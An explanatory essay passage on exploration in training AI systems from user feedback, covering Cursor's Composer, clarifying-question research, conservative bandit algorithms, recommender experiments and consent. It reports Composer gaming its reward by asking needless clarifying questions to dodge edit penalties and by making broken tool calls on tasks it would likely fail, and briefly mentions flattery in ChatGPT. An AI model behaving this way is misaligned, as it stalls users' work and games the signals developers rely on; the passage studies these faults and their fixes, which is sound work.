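Cursor tracked Composer's edit rate, which at one point was falling steeply. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written, so training had taught it to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of what they call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. They changed the reward, and the edit rate stabilised.

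They don't explain the quirk, but a simple reward can have the same effect. Suppose first that the reward works as in the earlier example of declining to answer, with +1 for a right edit, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a question. The model should then ask when it has a 40% chance of getting the edit right, and go ahead if the user's answer raises the chance to 80%. Now suppose that wrong edits still cost 1 but right ones earn nothing:

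| Chance that the edit is right | Edit, if right edits earn +1 | Edit, if right edits earn 0 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 99% | +0.98 | −0.01 | 0 |

Under the second reward, asking another question is always better than editing, however clear the request has become.

One remedy is to give a question the reward of the edit that follows it, minus a penalty for the delay. If right edits earn +1, wrong edits earn −1 and the penalty is 0.1, a question that raises the chance of a right edit from 40% to 80% has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with −0.2 for editing straight away. If the chance is already 80% and an answer would raise it only to 82%, the model should edit, because the expected reward is 0.6 for editing and 0.54 for asking.

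More exploration would not have solved this problem, just as it would not have solved flattery in ChatGPT, because the reward favoured the behaviour. Exploration matters again once the reward has changed, as it did for the robots of Christiano and colleagues, because the policy has to produce some edits before the new reward can reinforce them. This is a good reason to catch a falling edit rate early, before edits become as rare as answers did in the experiments on declining.

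Composer also learned to avoid penalties by making broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A tool call is an instruction to do something such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left sessions with broken calls out of the training data, so those sessions could not reinforce anything directly. Instead, failed attempts with valid calls probably made valid calls less likely, and some of that probability moved to broken ones. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples.

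Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit the reward in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done object to behavior that a benchmark would not penalize. This is true only to the extent that users' displeasure affects the reward. With the clarifying questions it evidently did not, and Cursor's staff discovered the problem by monitoring the edit rate.

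For a later model, Cursor added feedback on what to do instead. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of a session with hundreds of tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist. That mistake hardly affects the final reward. The developers insert a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's token probabilities. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, which steers it towards a valid call as well as away from the wrong one.

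### When raters undervalue questions

Composer asked too many questions because its reward didn't penalize them. Ordinary RLHF may have the opposite fault, since annotators who judge single replies can undervalue a useful question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why chat models often answer ambiguous requests, such as a question about football that may refer to either of two sports, without asking what the user means.

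Their method judges a question by what comes of it:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to the questions.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. The response that leads to the expected answer for the most users wins the comparison. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

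Zhang and colleagues trained three models with DPO and tested them on short factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the models' answers match the answers different users expected (100 is a perfect match).

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained only on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
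| Always asks, then trained on single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

A reward model trained on millions of single-reply comparisons did little to improve the questions the two newer models asked, while judging questions by the final answer improved them for all three models. This supports the idea that single-reply preferences are a poor guide to which question to ask. It is less direct evidence that these preferences stop models from asking at all, because the models in those rows always asked a question.

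The models that always asked also scored higher than those that could choose whether to ask, which did so about 56% to 61% of the time. This is because F1 does not penalise taking up the user's time. A developer who used this score as the only reward would encourage constant questions, as Cursor did by accident. Zhang and colleagues report the number of turns separately, and their rule for ties favours direct answers.

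The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Even on unambiguous questions, Llama 2 scored 38.3 when it asked for clarification first and 25.4 when it answered at once. The simulator had access to the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it, but other replies could still have included hints.

### Extra attempts that users never see

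Users who have answered a question or judged an edit will not want to judge seven more versions of it. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (November 2026), Tan, Li and colleagues study an assistant that gets one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback. They call the result an "exploration bottleneck" because a better approach may remain untried.

This differs from the related problem of withheld suggestions and missing edits. The study's assistant always gets feedback, and it receives a reward of zero, the lowest possible, if it doesn't deliver a valid file, so it never gains by avoiding the task. The study measures how much a model loses by trying only one approach, not by trying nothing.

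In their remedy, self-rewarded exploration, the model makes extra attempts in private. The system saves the state of the workspace before each task. After the user has judged the real attempt, the model tries the task seven more times in separate copies of that workspace. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a list of criteria and scores the new attempts against them. The policy then trains on the differences between those scores. The system leaves the real attempt's score out of this comparison because the frozen copy's scores tend to be too high. A good attempt that the user rated 0.6 would look poor beside private attempts that the frozen copy rated 0.7.

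Tan and colleagues tested the method on a Gemma model in the 4-billion-parameter class, using long series of office and AI research tasks with simulated users. Training on the real attempts alone raised the average score during use by 5.63 points on research tasks and lowered it by 0.44 on office tasks, compared with the untrained model. Training on both real and private attempts raised it by 10.66 points on research tasks and 4.54 on office tasks, compared with the same baseline. Doubling the number of updates from real attempts on the research tasks did not close the gap, so extra computation does not explain the difference.

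They also prove a condition under which picking the highest-scoring of several attempts is better on average than making a single attempt. Suppose that the best of seven attempts is on average 0.3 better than a single attempt, and that the model's scores are off by at most 0.1, apart from any error that all seven share. The highest-scoring attempt is then at most 0.2 worse than the best one, so it is still on average at least 0.1 better than a single attempt.

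Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated sessions, where the model makes several attempts at each coding task and learns from the differences in their rewards. Both its average score and the score of its best attempt out of several rose during training, so the model became more reliable without losing alternative solutions. Cursor left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to avoid magnifying tiny differences between equally correct attempts. Composer 2 still developed bad habits in simulated training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The developers watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

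A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) describes how the company combines the two sources. It uses feedback from users to identify valuable behaviour and to come up with tests and harder training tasks. The model then practises on those tasks with rewards designed for them. Practising away from users can make the model better at an edit it has been avoiding, but the company can only guess whether users want that edit at that moment until the model offers it to some of them.

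## Video recommendation: what exploration costs users and what it returns

When a system tries a new kind of response on its users, some of them will get a worse one. Developers of chat assistants have seldom published how much this hurts users or what benefits it later brings, and even Cursor's figures only compare whole versions of a model. There is better evidence from recommender systems, which choose the videos, films or songs that a service suggests, because researchers have tested exploration in them on real people.

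A recommender can converge prematurely in the same way as a chat model. A new video has no viewers, so the system has no evidence that anyone likes it. The system therefore recommends other videos, and the new one remains without viewers.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the benefit

Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no change in engagement, or even a fall. Suppose a video service shows untested videos to half of its users. Most of these videos are poor, so these users' satisfaction falls by 1 point. But their reactions also help the service find some good videos, which it then recommends to everyone, raising satisfaction by 2 points. The exploring half gains 1 point overall and the other half gains 2, so the A/B test shows that exploration lowers satisfaction by 1 point, although both halves are more satisfied than before.

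Researchers at a short-form video platform with billions of users designed live experiments to avoid this problem. They divided the videos as well as the users, so that a good video discovered by one group could not benefit the other. Each group's share of the videos has to match its share of the users. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each new video would get a twentieth of the viewers it would get if everyone explored. Giving those users only 5% of the videos keeps the number of viewers per video the same.

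With the groups separated, exploration increased the number of videos that could find an audience. To test whether having more such videos benefits viewers, the researchers removed some from the recommendations. The number of satisfied users fell, and the loss grew over time, so a short test would have underestimated it.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it connects two separate effects. Exploration increased the supply of good videos, and a smaller supply reduced satisfaction. Neither result measures the net benefit of a single trial after subtracting the downside for the people who watched the poor videos.

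An A/B test of exploration in a chat assistant would have the same flaw if feedback from both groups trained the next model. To avoid it, the developer would need to train a separate policy for each group, using only that group's feedback, so each policy would learn from less feedback than the full service provides. A video platform can compensate by shrinking the catalogue, but a chat assistant has no fixed catalogue of responses to divide.

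### How much exploration people tolerate

In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) tested how people react to exploration by asking more than 600 of them to choose a film from an invented streaming service. The service recommended five films at a time based on the person's shortlist, and between none and all five were exploratory, depending on the condition. According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, the researchers picked the exploratory films at random to learn the worst that exploration could do.

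With one or two random films, people did not rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent. Ratings fell once the number of random films passed a fairly sharp threshold. People also clicked on fewer recommendations and added fewer to their shortlists, so heavy exploration left the system with less feedback to learn from.

A simple model shows why the first few exploratory films do users so little harm. Suppose an ordinary recommendation appeals to a person half the time, a random film appeals 5% of the time, and the person needs only one appealing film.

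| Random films among the five | Chance that at least one film appeals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 23% |

In the model, more people find something they like when the service spreads its trials across all users. If everyone gets one random film, 94% find something they like. If one person in five gets five random films and the rest get none, only 82% do, even though the service tests just as many films. Schnabel and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their experiment and recommended mixing a little exploration into every page rather than showing a few people only exploratory recommendations.

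The study was limited because participants used an invented service for a single task, so they could not tire of poor recommendations over weeks. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a small loss, which would add up across millions of users.

Later work suggests tolerance varies between people, but the evidence is weaker. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) looked for the point where more exploration stops benefiting a user. They used logged data from MovieLens, a film-rating site, and Last.fm, a music service. Four recommendation models generated lists for past users, and the researchers checked how often a list contained the item the user had chosen next. They compared this hit rate across lists with different amounts of variety.

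On Last.fm, one model's hit rate fell steadily as variety increased, while another's rose at first and then levelled off. The curves for MovieLens were flatter. Many users in both datasets stopped benefiting early, and on MovieLens this was especially common among users with short histories.

None of these users saw the recommendations, so a recommended song that was new to someone and that they would have loved counted as a miss unless they had found it on their own. The measure therefore undervalues the discoveries that exploration is meant to produce. The finding about short histories may also be partly an artefact of how Ayiku and colleagues define a user's limit, which is the first increase in variety that doesn't raise the hit rate. Someone with few recorded choices can easily have no hits at two successive levels of variety, which counts as reaching the limit.

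*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) found a similar pattern with 300 simulated users. A language model received a list of films a person had watched, then chose between an exploratory set of recommendations and a familiar one.

| Films in the user's history | Films recommended | Simulated users preferring exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 37.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 72.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 60.8% |

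Bianchi warns that no real users checked these preferences. The recommendations also scored poorly on the usual measure. With or without exploration, at most 3% of the lists contained a film that the person had rated highly in data held back for testing, compared with 65% to 80% for a standard method. The language model may have been choosing the more interesting-looking of two lists that a real person would have ignored.

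A chat assistant has less room for harmless trials than any of these systems. It usually gives one response, so an exploratory response replaces the ordinary one, like a page with five random films rather than one. An assistant could show two responses side by side, but the user would have to read both and might not be able to tell which is correct.

### Keeping losses within a budget

If a service can't hide its trials among good recommendations, it can limit how much they cost in total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, gave this idea a precise form. A company has a baseline, an option that it already uses, and wants to test alternatives without ever falling too far behind. If the baseline earns an average reward of μ₀ and the company will accept losing a fraction α, the total expected reward after t interactions must be at least

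(1 − α) · μ₀ · t.

This must hold at every t, so a company can't lose heavily in its first month and promise to recover later.

Suppose that the baseline earns 0.5 per interaction and α is 0.05. Over 1,000 interactions, the baseline would earn 500, and the limit allows the total to fall to 475. That leaves room for 50 trials that earn nothing, since each loses 0.5. If the trials earned 0.4 instead, each would lose only 0.1, and there would be room for 250.

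But the company can't run all 50 worthless trials at the start. Each use of the baseline earns 0.5 and the limit requires only 0.475, so it adds 0.025 to the budget. A worthless trial earns nothing, so it subtracts 0.475. The company must therefore use the baseline 19 times before the first such trial, and can then run one in every 20 interactions.

Since nobody knows in advance what a trial will earn, the algorithm in *Conservative Bandits* combines optimism about what to try with pessimism about what it can afford:

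1. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each option.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper end, as optimistic exploration normally would.
3. It estimates the budget after this choice, using the lower end of the range for every alternative it has tried.
4. If the budget would still be at least zero, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

The company chooses in advance the probability that the guarantee holds, such as 95%. The guarantee covers average rewards, so the rewards the company actually receives can still fall below the limit by chance.

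The limit also needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero, which a reward model doesn't provide. In the spreadsheet example, a hedge scores 0.6 and a botched repair scores 0, so with α at 0.05 the policy could botch 5% of repairs. If every score were 10 higher, the optimal policy would be the same, but the limit would allow an average loss of 0.53 (5% of 10.6), and the policy could botch 88% of repairs. A developer would do better to apply the limit to something like the share of users whose problem was solved.

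### What the guarantee costs in learning speed

Researchers measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. For a standard optimistic algorithm with K alternatives, the worst-case regret over n interactions grows roughly as √(nK). Wu and colleagues prove that their limit adds a term that grows roughly as

K/(α · μ₀).

With a baseline of 0.5, dividing K by α · μ₀ multiplies it by 40 when α is 0.05 and by 200 when α is 0.01. Tightening the limit to a fifth of its value therefore makes this part of the loss five times as large. The term hardly grows with the number of interactions, so it matters less to a service with many users, but a small service may never have enough interactions for it to become minor.

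A simpler plan is to use the baseline until the budget can cover every loss that might follow, and then explore freely. This multiplies the whole regret by about 1/(α · μ₀), whereas the algorithm from Wu and colleagues only adds a term. They also prove that every algorithm must incur roughly that much added regret, even if the limit applies only at the end. In their simulations, with α at 0.1, the cautious algorithm eventually did almost as well as the unrestricted one.

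The early delay can still be long. Suppose there is a single alternative with a true value of 0.6, and the guarantee has a 5% chance of failing. Under the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two formulas for the plausible range, the lower end stays at zero for more than 90 trials. Until then, the algorithm counts every trial as worth nothing, even though the alternative is better than the baseline. If one interaction in 20 is a trial, the delay lasts over 1,800 interactions.

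Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, confirm that such algorithms are often too cautious and use the baseline for a very long time. They simulated a version that was given its exact remaining budget, and its regret was almost the same as with no limit. Most of the delay therefore came from underestimating how well past trials had gone. Their improved algorithm counts the rewards that trials actually earned, with a margin for chance. When the most promising option is too risky, it looks for another that fits the budget before returning to the baseline.

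They also propose checking the limit only at set times, such as every few days. This speeds up learning because the algorithm can recover from a bad start before the next check. The company may care only about the total at each checkpoint, but a recovery in the average on the third day doesn't help a user who received a bad response on the first.

Katariya, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving*, object that a limit on total reward still allows an occasional page where every recommendation is terrible. They apply a stricter rule to each page. In the version they analyse, at most one item on a page may be worse than the item it replaces. To test five new films, the system shows five pages, each with one new film and four that are at least as good as the usual ones. The system also updates the usual list as it finds better films, because keeping the old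 ones would permanently limit the quality of its recommendations. This is the approach that worked in the experiment by Schnabel and colleagues, but it needs several items on a page, so an assistant that gives one response can't use it.

### Learning while serving users

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction to RLHF by separating training from deployment. During training, only the quality of the final policy matters, so the system can show annotators the two responses it is most uncertain about, even if both are bad. During deployment, the people judging the responses also use them, so every bad response counts as a loss.

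Their measure of regret in deployment is the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two responses shown. In the spreadsheet example, a good attempt has a reward of 0.8, a hedge 0.6 and a botched repair 0. Showing a good attempt beside a hedge gives a regret of 0.1, and beside a botched repair, 0.4. An earlier measure counted only one of the two responses, so a system could have used the other to explore without increasing its measured regret.

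Their algorithm for deployment chooses a pair in two steps:

1. It keeps only responses that could still be the best, given the uncertainty about how they compare with the others.
2. Among these, it shows the two whose difference is most uncertain.

Suppose the system estimates an attempt to be 0.1 worse than a hedge, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The attempt might be better, so the system keeps it as an option. The system drops a vague reply estimated to be 0.5 worse, with an uncertainty of 0.2. It might still ask an annotator about the vague reply during training, but it would not show that reply to a user during deployment. If later feedback reduces the uncertainty about the attempt to 0.05 and the estimate doesn't change, the system drops the attempt too.

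Li and colleagues prove that total regret grows with the square root of the number of interactions. Quadrupling the interactions doubles the total regret, so the average regret per interaction halves. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. The bound can also be very large when rewards vary widely, because comparing a good response with a very poor one reveals little.

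The experiment simulated deployment by dividing UltraFeedback into 20 parts and processing them in order. The proposed method earned more reward and won more comparisons than showing random responses, the two highest-scoring ones, or the best and the worst. No users were waiting for these answers, so the experiment supports the selection rule but doesn't measure how much exploration worsens users' experience.

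How well the method protects users also depends on how accurate its estimates are. If nobody has judged a response, its range of plausible rewards is wide, so it may pass the first step even if it is very bad. Having paid raters judge such responses first, as in the Gemma experiments, would narrow that range before any user sees them.

### When a bad trial does more than waste time

A person who dislikes a video can skip it within seconds, so the system quickly learns that the trial failed. But when someone thanks an assistant for a faulty spreadsheet formula, the failed trial looks like a success.

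The size of the harm also differs. In *Conservative Bandits*, an option's average reward can't fall below zero, so the worst a trial can do is fail to help. Suppose a harmful answer is worth −10. It then falls 10.5 short of the earlier baseline of 0.5, and the slack of 25, which would have covered 50 worthless trials, covers only two harmful answers. If the developer scores a harmful answer as 0 because the user left without reacting, the budget will appear to be intact.

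A limit on the average can also permit serious harm to one person as long as enough others benefit slightly. This may be acceptable for a video service, where each user gains or loses a few minutes of entertainment. It is harder to justify when one person receives dangerous advice and a thousand others receive slightly better wording. A developer can exclude requests where bad advice could be dangerous and use the exploration budget only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

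In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) distinguishes exploration in ordinary conversation from exploration in medicine. Exploration by a chatbot resembles a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Chatbot engineers can run such experiments freely because the stakes are usually lower than in medicine. To learn this way when to recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, they would have to give the drug to some patients at random, withhold it from others and follow what happened. Weisenthal considers the main obstacle ethical rather than practical, and notes that medical trials have strict oversight for this reason.

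The boundary is hard to apply to a general assistant, because it answers questions about both films and medicines. Weisenthal expects patients to use chatbots for medical purposes long before regulators approve them. A developer therefore can't treat the whole product as low-stakes and explore on every request. The system has to assess the stakes of each request, and it will sometimes misjudge them.

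### Consent and who bears the trials

There is a reasonable case for experimenting without asking each user. Any new version of an assistant is a trial, because its effects are uncertain. Giving it to a small random group exposes fewer people than releasing it to everyone, and comparing that group with other users can reveal problems that a full release would hide. Users also lose out if there are no trials, because everyone keeps receiving the inferior response. The removal experiment on the video platform suggests that such losses can grow without showing up in a short test.

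These arguments justify running some trials, but they don't show that users have agreed to take part. Unlike a paid annotator, a user may not know that the assistant chose a response partly to learn from it, and so has no reason to check that response more carefully than usual. The benefit goes mainly to the company and to later users. Someone who asks one question and never returns can get a worse response because of a trial without benefiting from what the assistant learns.

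Asking for consent would itself affect the results. People who opt in to experimental responses may be more experienced, more patient or better at spotting mistakes than those who don't. A policy trained on their reactions could take risks that suit them but harm others. A developer could reduce this problem by labelling exploratory responses for everyone and offering the ordinary response as an alternative, although the label would influence people's judgments. Bianchi's system instead lets users decide how much exploration they want, but it gets less feedback from people who prefer none.

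The trials may also be spread unevenly across users. Suppose a system needs 400 trials to learn how to handle any one type of request. If users make that type of request a million times, 0.04% of the requests become trials, but if they make it only 10,000 times, 4% do. People with unusual requests, such as those who work in a rare programming language, would therefore have a much larger share of their requests used as trials. They might also gain the most, since the system serves them worst to begin with.

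New users present a similar difficulty. A personalised system has the least data on them, so directed exploration would show them the most exploratory recommendations, but results from logged data and simulated users suggest that they may also tolerate exploration least. Ayiku and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of exploration to each user. Exploring less with new users would protect them from bad recommendations, but the system would learn their preferences more slowly, and those who left early would never benefit from what it learned.

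A total budget does not prevent this unevenness. The 50 worthless trials in the earlier example could go to 50 different people or all to one person, and the company would meet its limit either way. Applying the same limit to each person would be fairer, but someone who used the service fewer than 20 times would never receive a trial that might be worthless. The system would have to learn about occasional users from the reactions of frequent users, whose needs may differ.
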